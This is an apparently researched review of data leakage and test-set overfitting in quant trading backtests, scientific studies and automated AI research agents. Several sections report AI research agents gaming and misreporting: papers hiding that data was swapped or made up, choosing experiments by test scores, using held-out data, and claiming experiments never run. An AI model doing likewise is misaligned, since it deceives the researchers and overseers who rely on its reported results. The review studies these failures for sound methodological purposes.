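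A stricter evaluator can't make up for poor proposals. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a very small language model write rules for two tasks: scheduling factory jobs and deciding which computing tasks vehicles should hand to roadside units. The model proposed 20 rules in each of 100 sessions per task. Evaluators of three strengths then checked the same 20 rules, and each picked the one with the best training score among those it had passed.

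The weak and medium evaluators picked the same rule in almost every session. The strictest evaluator changed the choice in 14 scheduling sessions and improved the result on new data in 10 of them. In the vehicle task, it changed the choice in 23 sessions and improved the result in only one. In one session, it rejected the rule that would have worked best, and the replacement scored zero.

These evaluators checked whether a rule broke practical constraints, such as deadlines, and had to pick a winner whenever any rule passed. The experiment therefore measures the quality of the chosen rule and has no count of false admissions to compare with that of Qu and colleagues. Stricter checks had not significantly improved the scheduling results. Adding 20 random rules to the model's 20 did, but it didn't help in the vehicle task.

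## Can correcting for the number of tries catch leakage?

The frozen evaluator judged each factor only on prices from after its submission, so a verdict could take years. Most trading searches avoid the wait by testing strategies on past prices, and financial researchers have developed corrections for the number of strategies tried. These corrections guard against luck but don't catch leakage. In August 2026, Gencay showed this with a strategy that was given the next day's returns. The best-known correction gave it a perfect value.

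### The Sharpe ratio

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 8/16, or 0.5.

A strategy with no edge can still score well by luck. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over *y* years is about 1/√*y*, or 0.45 for five years. Dividing the ratio by its standard error gives the *t*-statistic, and researchers usually call a result significant when the *t*-statistic exceeds about 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data to reach that threshold.

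Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that a t-statistic hurdle of 2 is too low for a field that has already tested hundreds of factors, and proposed 3.0 instead. Over five years, this raises the required Sharpe ratio from 0.89 to 1.34. But a fixed hurdle does not adjust for the number of strategies a particular search tried.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

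Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, made the hurdle depend on the search. Their method first estimates the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce:

SR₀ = √*V* × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e)) ]

*N* is the number of tries and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and γ (0.577) and e (2.718) are constants. The part in square brackets is roughly how many standard deviations above average the best of *N* independent noise scores will be.

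If someone tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices, the bracket is 2.24 and the spread √*V* is about 0.45, so the best strategy should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. This is why *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) advises against trying more than 45 variations on five years of daily data.

The second step measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, lies above this threshold:

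DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s*·SR + (κ − 1)·SR²/4) )

Here *T* is the number of returns, usually daily, and both Sharpe ratios are per day. The denominator adjusts for lopsided returns (the skewness *s*) and frequent extreme days (the kurtosis κ). It is often close to 1, so with yearly Sharpe ratios the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is roughly Φ((SR − SR₀)√*y*).

The DSR is the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was exactly SR₀ would have scored lower than the winner did. The usual pass mark is 0.95, but a DSR of 0.95 doesn't mean the strategy has a 95% chance of working. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists that kind of confusion among five common errors. Some evaluators combine the DSR with other tests. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) uses it as one of four criteria for admitting a strategy.

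### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a check that compares the strategies with one another. In Gencay's version, it works as follows:

1. Divide the design period, the years the search may use, into 16 blocks.
2. Pick eight blocks and find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
3. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
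4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks no better than the median on the other half. PBO should be about 0.5 if every strategy is noise, and it is close to 0 if one strategy is consistently better than the rest.

### A strategy that knows tomorrow's return

Gencay used shares of 453 large American companies, with 2017 to 2021 as the design period and 2022 to 2025 held out. The planted strategy traded on a feature that contained each share's return for the following day. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the held-out period, while buying and holding all the shares had Sharpe ratios of 1.15 and 0.60. The planted strategy's DSR was 1.00.

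The DSR formula assumes that each Sharpe ratio is accurate and corrects only for the luck of picking the best one. Luck contributed almost nothing to a score of 34.7. Given the spread of scores in Gencay's later search, the threshold would reach 34.7 only after more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries.

The PBO doesn't detect the leak either, because a strategy that uses the next day's returns ranks first on every half of the data. The held-out period also misses it, because holding out data exposes a strategy that fits chance patterns in one period, and this strategy used the next day's returns in whichever period it traded.

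Gencay left the planted strategy out of the log used to correct the other results. Adding it to a log of about 100 ordinary strategies would increase the spread so much that the threshold would rise to about 9, and only the planted strategy would pass.

### An honest search

Gencay then had GPT-4.1 build 100 strategies from an approved list of features that contained no future prices. The log listed 102 tries. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, with trading volume as a second signal, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design period.

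After 102 tries, the threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 1.21. The winner was 0.48 above it, or 1.07 standard errors over five years, which gives a DSR of 0.86. It needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 to pass. In the held-out period, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over four years, while buying and holding the shares earned 40.8%.

This strategy would have passed two simpler corrections. Its *t*-statistic was about 3.8, above both the threshold of 3.0 from Harvey and colleagues and the 3.3 required by a Bonferroni correction for 102 tries. The DSR is stricter because the winner has to beat the best score expected from luck by 1.6 standard errors. The held-out result supports that caution, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so it doesn't prove the strategy worthless.

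Because the test is strict, it can reject strategies that later make money. In five shorter searches of 18 tries each, all five winners made money in the held-out period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29, so none passed. An investor would have lost little by rejecting them, since they did about as well as buying and holding the shares. But a strategy that fails here may still have an edge, because failing means only that the evidence is too weak.

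### Why the overfitting probability gave no warning

The PBO of the 102-try search was 0.01, but this is not strong evidence that the winner was sound. The PBO depends only on rank, and most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could stay above the median with a small edge or none. Gencay gives this as the reason for the low value.

Both halves of every split come from 2017 to 2021. A strategy that suited those years as a whole would rank well on both halves, so the PBO would not show that the strategy was about to stop working.

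The PBO does give a warning when the winner's rank is unstable. In another of Gencay's searches, on 39 exchange-traded funds, the agent's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 in the design period and −0.23 afterwards. The PBO, calculated from the design period alone, was 0.80.

### What would a small leak look like?

The planted strategy is deliberately extreme, and Gencay notes that any reviewer seeing a two-digit Sharpe ratio should suspect the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured the effects of more ordinary mistakes by changing one rule at a time in otherwise identical backtests on American and Chinese shares. Without leaks, the Sharpe ratios were between −0.20 and 0.93.

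Two mistakes each added between 4 and 26 to the Sharpe ratio of every model that learned from the data. One was computing rolling averages with up to three days of future data. The other was using a day's closing price to decide on a trade at that morning's opening price.

Three other mistakes had little effect:

- scaling the inputs with averages from the whole sample, including later years
- estimating which shares move together from returns on both sides of the trading date
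- buying at the same closing price that the signal was computed from

Each of these changed the average Sharpe ratio of the four more complex models by between −0.01 and 0.11 in either market. The largest increase for any single model was 0.48.

An increase of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from noise when the standard error is 0.45, so it just looks like a slightly better strategy. But a leak doesn't have to be much larger to change the verdict. If a leak had added 0.3 to every score in the honest search, the spread and the threshold would have stayed the same, but the winner's Sharpe ratio would have risen to 1.99 and its DSR to about 0.96, which is high enough for the evaluator to accept it.

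Data cleaning that looks routine can also leak a lot. Researchers often remove extreme returns as likely errors. If they set the cutoff using the full sample, they may remove losses that an investor at the time would have suffered. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) describes such filters that raised reported Sharpe ratios from 0.5 to above 5.

Counting tries doesn't catch leaks through feedback either. Even with a complete log of 101 tries, the composite noise signal would still pass the DSR, because it scored 8 and the threshold would be just under 5. Testing on held-out prices would at least expose the composite, though it didn't expose the strategy that had access to the next day's returns.

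Counting tries and blocking leaks solve different problems, so a search needs both. GPT-4.1's tools gave it no access to future prices, but it still produced a strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18.

### Why the log has to be complete

To correct for luck, an evaluator needs the true number of tries and the spread of their scores. Bailey and colleagues observe that academic articles and investment proposals almost never disclose the number of tries. In Gencay's system, the agent can build strategies only through a fixed set of tools, and every backtest goes through one program that logs it, so the agent can't run an unrecorded test.

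The count can decide the verdict. With the same winner and the same spread of scores, the formula gives these approximate results for the honest search:

| Tries counted | Threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 22 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

A researcher who reported only the winning strategy would have had an almost perfect result. The strategy would have passed even if the researcher had logged only 22 of the 102 tries.

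The correction also has to use the number of tries the strategy was selected from. Buying and holding the shares had a DSR of 0.45 when Gencay corrected it for the agent's 102 tries, but the agent's search hadn't produced that strategy. Treated as a single strategy chosen in advance, it had a DSR of 0.99.

Other studies show how hard it is to reconstruct a missing log. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimates the spread from seven variants because its authors could rerun only those, although the documented tries varied more settings than those seven did. *QuantCortex* (2026) has an incomplete history of tries, so it reports ordinary statistics that apply only to the strategies in the study.

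Counting every logged try can also set a threshold that no realistic strategy could meet. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts 545 tries but has only 139 days of test data, so its threshold is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. Most of the tries measured something other than a trading strategy's performance, such as how well a model's forecasts matched later returns. Such tries belong in the count only if they influenced the choice of strategy, and a log may not show whether they did.

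Even Gencay's log starts with the agent's first proposal, so it omits the strategies that other people had already tested on the same markets. Nobody can count those earlier tries, but a language model has read about many of them, and the successful ones are more likely to have been published.

### How many tries are near-duplicates?

The threshold formula assumes independent tries, but agents often submit slight variations of one idea. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulated 500 worthless strategies. Luck raised the best score by 3.26 when the strategies were independent, but by only 0.77 when they were nearly identical. A correction for 500 independent tries would have allowed for 3.27 in both cases.

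*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up to the August study, measured this overlap in searches of about 100 tries. A method based on the average correlation between strategies gave an effective number of 10 to 32 independent tries, and a method that counts the independent patterns in the returns gave 6 to 8. If the earlier search had a similar overlap, its winner would pass under some of these counts and fail under the full count of 102. Merging duplicates would also change the spread, so the table above can't show which verdict is right.

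Using the full count is cautious, but near-duplicates can also lower the threshold. Suppose a log holds 30 tries and the agent adds 30 more with exactly average scores. The spread falls by about 30%, while the larger count raises the bracket in the formula by only about 13%. The threshold therefore falls by about a fifth, and a strategy that had failed may now pass. When the follow-up added 30 such tries to twelve recorded searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread reduced the fall to 0.05, and never letting the threshold go down eliminated it.

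The follow-up also applied the threshold during the search. Only one of 37 searches produced an accepted strategy, whereas all 16 searches without the threshold produced a strategy. The threshold was less strict than a DSR of 0.95, since a strategy only had to beat the best score expected from luck. The best of 100 independent noise strategies would do that about 43% of the time. The rate here was much lower, probably because the tries overlapped and trading costs pushed many scores below zero.

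None of these searches contained a strategy known to be good, so they don't show how many real discoveries the threshold would reject. The follow-up doesn't provide a correction that handles overlapping tries without this weakness. It leaves that to future work with e-values.

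## What has leakage done in scientific research?

Leakage produced false findings in science long before AI agents did research. It commonly occurs when researchers use a whole data set to choose which variables to study, then test those variables on part of the same data.

Suppose a researcher has blood samples from 50 people, 25 of whom have a certain disease, and measures the activity of 5,000 genes in each sample, none of which has anything to do with the disease. Using all 50 people's data, the researcher picks the 20 genes whose average activity differs most between the sick and the healthy. The researcher then sets aside a quarter of the people, trains a simple classifier on the rest and tests it on those set aside. On average, the classifier will be right about 98% of the time.

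With 25 people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages for a useless gene has a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations. Among 5,000 genes, the 20 largest differences average about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.9 standard deviations. One gene with a difference of that size would classify about 67% of people correctly. Twenty of them together are much more accurate, because their differences add up while much of the noise cancels out.

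The people set aside show the same differences because they were in the data when the researcher chose the genes. If a gene differs by 0.9 standard deviations across all 50 people, it will differ by 0.9 on average in a random quarter of them. In 50 new people, the 20 genes would show no difference on average, and the classifier would be right half the time. The researcher would also have measured about 50% accuracy by setting people aside first and choosing the genes using only the rest.

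Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that leakage had occurred in cancer research. Published rules seemed to identify tumours from a few genes with almost no errors, but researchers had tested the rules on tissue samples they had used to select the genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan corrected for this, the error rates were no longer close to zero.

Neuroscientists call the same mistake double dipping. A researcher scans volunteers while they look at faces and houses, finds the spot in the brain that responds most strongly to faces, and then uses the same scans to report how strongly that spot responds. The spot may well respond to faces, but the reported strength includes the random noise that helped make it the strongest. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals, all published in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 42% of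 them. This doesn't mean that the main conclusion of each of those papers was wrong.

### How many papers are affected?

A 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan listed 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, including medicine, biology and economics. By mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026). These totals can't show how common leakage is, because the list covers only fields where someone looked for errors and published the results. The list would grow as more people checked, even if the error rate stayed the same.

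Leakage can also mislead a whole field about which methods work. Many political scientists believed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks in those studies, the complex models did not do substantially better.

### Which kinds of leakage matter most?

Roth measured the effect of many kinds of leakage on 2,047 public data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The median data set had about 1,900 records and 18 variables. Roth analysed each data set correctly and then again with a single mistake, and compared the two AUC scores. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

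| Mistake | Average rise in AUC | Data sets where AUC rose |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the training when the test score looks best | 0.008 | 76% |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test records included | 0.021 | 80% |
| Reporting whichever of 10 models has the best test score | 0.040 | 92% |
| Reporting the best of 10 runs that differ only in their random numbers | 0.045 | 92% |

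Preparing the data before splitting off the test records, for example by scaling the variables or removing outliers, hardly mattered, although textbooks warn about this mistake the most. In nine experiments of this type, the average AUC never rose by more than 0.001, and in one it fell by 0.007. Scaling uses no outcomes, and adding a few hundred records barely changes a variable's average.

Sharma's *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with eight data sets. Scaling the variables or filling in missing values before splitting the data had almost no effect, but mistakes that used the test outcomes or copied test records raised the AUC by about 0.02.

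One of Sharma's tests shows how a meaningless variable can reveal the outcome. Sharma assigned records to random categories of about five, then replaced each category with the share of its members that had the outcome. The categories contained no information, but each record's own outcome was counted in its category's share. Logistic regression gained 0.059 with two records per category, where a record's own outcome makes up half of the share, and only 0.006 with fifty.

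Choosing variables on the full data raised the AUC by only 0.001 in Roth's typical data sets. The average rise was 0.018 in data sets with more than one variable for every ten records, and the rise reached 0.10 in some with about as many variables as records. The gene example has 100 variables per person, so far more of them can seem to predict the outcome by chance, which is why the mistake was so damaging in genetics.

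The effect of leakage also depends on the type of model. When Sharma copied 20% of the test records into the training data, a random forest gained 0.026 and logistic regression only 0.007. A random forest combines many decision trees and can memorise individual records, while logistic regression fits one simple formula to all the records. Roth compared six types of model and likewise found that those best at memorising gained most.

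Researchers can create near-copies by accident. If an outcome is rare, they often use a method called SMOTE to add artificial cases that blend real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, a test case may have a near-copy in the training set. In Roth's experiments, the blends inflated scores as much as plain copies did. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular data set on customers leaving a phone company, reports that SMOTE inflated the results, but that giving the rare cases more weight, which creates no new records, did not.

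Roth also looked at data in which the order of events matters. Splitting such data at random creates look-ahead, because the model can train on later records and predict earlier ones. On 14 data sets with real dates, random splitting raised the AUC by an average of 0.023. The evidence is weak, since the AUC rose in only 57% of them. The largest rise, 0.12 for card fraud, shrank to 0.013 when Roth used the full data set instead of a sample.

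### Picking the best of several models

The experiment on picking a model by its test score drew on 19 models. Roth varied how many of them the researcher could choose from:

| Models to choose from | Average change in AUC | Data sets where AUC rose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

Roth also reports a standardised effect, the average change divided by its standard deviation across data sets. Before analysing the results, Roth split the data sets into two halves, one for forming hypotheses and one for confirming them. With ten models to choose from, the standardised effect was 0.94 in the first half and 0.92 in the second. The close match rules out a chance result, but any flaw in the comparison would affect both halves equally.

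The result for a single model suggests such a flaw. A researcher with only one model has nothing to choose from, so peeking can't change the score. Yet the AUC was 0.021 lower than in the correct analysis. Roth attributes the drop to noise, because a single test score fluctuates more than the average over several test portions that Roth compared it with. But noise would raise the score about as often as lower it, so it would nearly cancel out in an average over 2,000 data sets, and the drop is about 25 standard errors from zero.

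A more likely explanation is that the correct analysis has a built-in advantage of about 0.02. It would have this advantage if it used cross-validation to find a good model, although Roth describes the choice of model as random. If the analysis does have this advantage, the single-model result is the fairer comparison, and choosing among ten models raises the AUC by about 0.06.

Part of that rise is real, because some of the models are better than others. The rest is error that would disappear on new data. Roth estimates that this error is about 90% of the rise at 2,000 records and 8% at 100,000. For this estimate, Roth treats the gain from repeating a run with different random numbers as a measure of luck.

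The 90% figure is doubtful. A gain from luck should shrink with the square root of the number of records, so a gain of 0.059 at 2,000 records should fall to about 0.037 at 5,000. It fell to 0.007, perhaps because Roth used a different group of data sets at the larger sizes. In a separate experiment, picking the best of ten random-forest runs gained only 0.016. The rise from choosing among ten models was also about as large on big data sets as on small ones, which suggests much of it was real improvement.

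### Programs that write whole papers

Automated researchers can make all these mistakes without anyone watching. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults, with a separate experiment for each fault.

Researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether two programs, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, trained on test data. A program that learns the true rule perfectly will then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score is a sign that it learned the test labels. Agent Laboratory exceeded this limit in one of 20 runs, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%.

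Luo and colleagues found no training on test data in the programs' code. In these runs, the programs had instead used only part of the data provided or made up their own, so the limit did not apply. Some of the finished papers didn't mention this, so their readers could have believed a false score of 100%.

They also measured how strongly test scores influenced the programs' choice of which experiment to pursue or report. For each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else alone. These are the programs' choices over 200 trials:

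| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original scores | Agent Laboratory: reversed | AI Scientist v2: original scores | AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the published results, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The best of their test scores will overstate that accuracy by about half a percentage point on a test set of 10,000 examples, the size used in the experiment, and by nearly five points on a test set of 100.

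The other two faults concern which results a program selects, not leakage. Luo and colleagues offered the programs 20 data sets of increasing difficulty under coded names. When The AI Scientist v2 was also given the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four data sets on the list. In the last experiment, the programs had two equally valid measures of success, one of which noise had lowered. Neither program consistently reported the more favorable measure.

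### Auditing the paper or the whole record

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could spot the faults. They gave the model Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects for each fault, half of which had it. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time:

| Auditor's accuracy | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
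| All four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |

A 2026 version of the study has similar figures of 53.7% and 81.5%, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

The result for leakage probably exaggerates the difference. Neither program had trained on test data, so Luo and colleagues created the leaky projects by editing the code and the logs. They don't describe changing the papers, so an auditor who read only the paper may have had nothing to find. A real leak can leave traces in a paper, such as an implausibly high score. This objection applies less to the result for selection, because the programs did select on test results on their own.

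The auditor was also unreliable with the full record. It caught 83% of the leaky projects but wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. If one project in ten had a leak, only about 30% of the flagged projects would be leaky.

### When leakage looks like skill

If leakage raises scores, ranking agents by score favors those that leak. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an October study, reports that most of the agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks had at least one methodological fault, such as leakage or poor validation, however strong the model was. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher reported accuracy. This is only a correlation, and tasks that make leakage easy may also make high accuracy easy.

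*LeakBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence from agents that built models to make predictions about hospital patients. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the leakage audit. Using records of 430,731 admissions, agents chose variables that a doctor could not have known when the prediction was due, such as the length of the stay and late laboratory results. In one comparison, removing the leaking variables reduced the model's score from an apparent 0.28 to 0.14. All four small local models tested used such variables, even when the instructions did not especially stress accuracy.

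Stronger models may avoid some leaks. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models and predicted their scores. Each forecast covered 20 days, so the outcomes of neighbouring periods largely overlapped. Agents that held out random periods therefore tested their models on outcomes that were partly in the training data. In 26 of the 28 runs where agents did this, they overestimated the score by more than 0.2.

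Claude Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in five and Claude Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and chose a split that avoided it. When the instructions required such a split, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.05.

An agent may even treat a leaked result as confirmation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to reproduce a study on sorting electrical pulses into classes. The agent made its own data by giving each class a characteristic pulse shape and adding noise. It then "cleaned" each pulse by fitting the formula it had used to create the shapes, which recovered the features that defined the class. Accuracy rose by 28.8 points, exactly as in the published study. The agent took the match as proof that its method worked, but *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* attributes the gain to the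 leak.

### How much of the problem is leakage?

Leakage is one of many defects in papers written by agents, and not the most common. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The scientists who wrote those papers supplied the research directions and the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. A language model then checked the 135 submissions against their code and logs.

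Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. A paper could have several defects:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

Only the last of these defects is leakage, and it affected 17% of all papers, or one in five of those that failed. The agents' instructions included the rules of conduct from the start, so ignorance can't explain these cases. The other defects also lead to false findings, but hiding the test data would not prevent an agent from inventing an experiment.

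The 84% failure rate is high partly because a single failed item was enough to fail the whole check. Reviewers of papers by FARS, another automated research system, also checked claims against code and logs, but formally recorded an integrity violation in only 16.7% of 282 reviews. *FARS* (2026) reports that 44% of the reviews still described at least one integrity problem, though neither figure is a leakage rate.

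Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine agents, as the judge. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers. Only two other agents had any papers pass, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. GPT-6 Astra may have favored its own papers through preference leakage, so the ranking of the agents is less certain than the high overall failure rate.

The 17% may also be too low an estimate of how often agents leak when they have the chance. About half of the research directions were exploratory, such as finding out when a method fails, and some of these may have involved no held-out data.

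## When does leakage do little harm?

Researchers in image recognition tested their programs on the same images for about a decade and used each program's score to design the next. By the reasoning behind the composite signal, this could have made the scores worthless. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* reported frequent damage of this kind on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Two large studies in 2019 found very little such damage.

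### New test sets for old models

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two standard image collections, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took new images from the original sources and had people check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on both sets.

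Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The margin of error was about one point, so chance can't explain these drops.

Overfitting to the old test images could explain a drop of that size. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that an analyst who adapts to the scores of *k* models on *n* test cases can inflate a score by about √(*k*/*n*). For 500 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, this is about 10 percentage points.

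But adaptation to the old images doesn't explain the pattern of losses. Later models had more opportunity to adapt, yet they lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet it came with 1.11. The ranking of the models barely changed.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked several people whether each image showed a given object, and built three ImageNet test sets from the answers. One set contained the images people picked most often, and models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test. The main set contained images picked about as often as the originals, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it. All the images had correct labels, so the choice of images alone changed the average score by about 14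 points.

The study can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount. Roth cites the drop on ImageNet as evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores, but Recht and colleagues concluded that such inflation was unlikely.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle avoids the problem of harder images by splitting a single test set, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and their scores on the private part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

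Of these competitions, 34 used accuracy as the score. In 29 of them, the average public score was within about two points of the private score, and it was too low about as often as too high. The other five had obvious faults. One had a split that wasn't random, three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

The best submissions are the most likely to have adapted to the public scores. In the four largest accuracy competitions, one of which had 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores of the top 10% differed by about one point at most. Many of these gaps were still larger than a random split alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. They didn't study changes in rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores often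 swap places by chance.

### Do agents do more damage?

Some recent work also finds little harm from automated tuning. In about 60% of the searches examined in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), further tuning never led to a setting that did worse on new data than an earlier one.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to directly measure the effect of this practice. For eight models on each of five tasks, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and picked the best, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the other tasks.

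The inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 35 of the 40 cases. That comparison slightly understates the problem, because random variation averages out over many runs and this bias doesn't. The more useful result is that a model overtook a rival in only two of the 40 cases when all the models used the test set for tuning, but in 18 when only that model did. The settings were chosen at random, though, so no search used earlier scores to choose later settings.

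Agents can learn from repeated validation scores without overfitting much. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of scores on validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Performance on a hidden holdout closely followed the validation scores on all eight tasks. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score above all else, validation and holdout scores differed by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

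*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can accept many false improvements and still end with a good system. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest types. The simplest evaluator accepted whichever change gained most on 2,000 reused examples, however small the gain. About 19% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples, yet its final program was 7.04 points more accurate than the original. With a much stricter evaluator, which accepted no false improvements, the program gained 7.02 points.

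Reusing the same examples wasn't the main cause of the false admissions. An ordinary 5% test on those examples cut false admissions from 75 to four over 30 runs, and a Bonferroni correction, which doesn't account for adaptation, cut them to zero. The language model got its detailed feedback from separate data, so this loop leaked much less than one that returns test scores.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which evolves ideas for training language models, didn't test whether its best ideas work at a larger scale or on other data.

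### Why was there so little damage?

**The test sets were large.** With 50,000 images, a model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could use such a test set to estimate the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one point, with 95% confidence, if they had fixed all the models in advance. Many search loops have far less data. A score on the 40 mathematics problems used by ZayxShawn has a standard error of up to 8 points, and Gallego typically measured programs on three configurations.

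**The models were similar.** On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Shared errors cancel out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share *d* of the *n* test cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*). For ImageNet, this is 0.17 points, compared with 0.28 if the errors had been independent.

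An agent that makes small edits also produces similar candidates, but small edits tend to bring small gains, which are harder to tell from noise. Similarity does not protect against a program that treats the measured cases differently from the rest, like the one with a fast path for degree 2.

The number of possible answers matters too. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) found that tests with many categories are harder to overfit. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a test of whether a share price rises or falls has two.

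**Little information reached the next design.** Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly build on the current best model and ignore failures, so they use only a small part of the information in the scores. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the numerical score with one bit indicating whether the agent had beaten its best result so far. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

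Bertran and colleagues also had a model summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too short to contain many test answers. A fresh agent given only this summary and the training data came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The approach follows *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which estimates overfitting from the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild a model.

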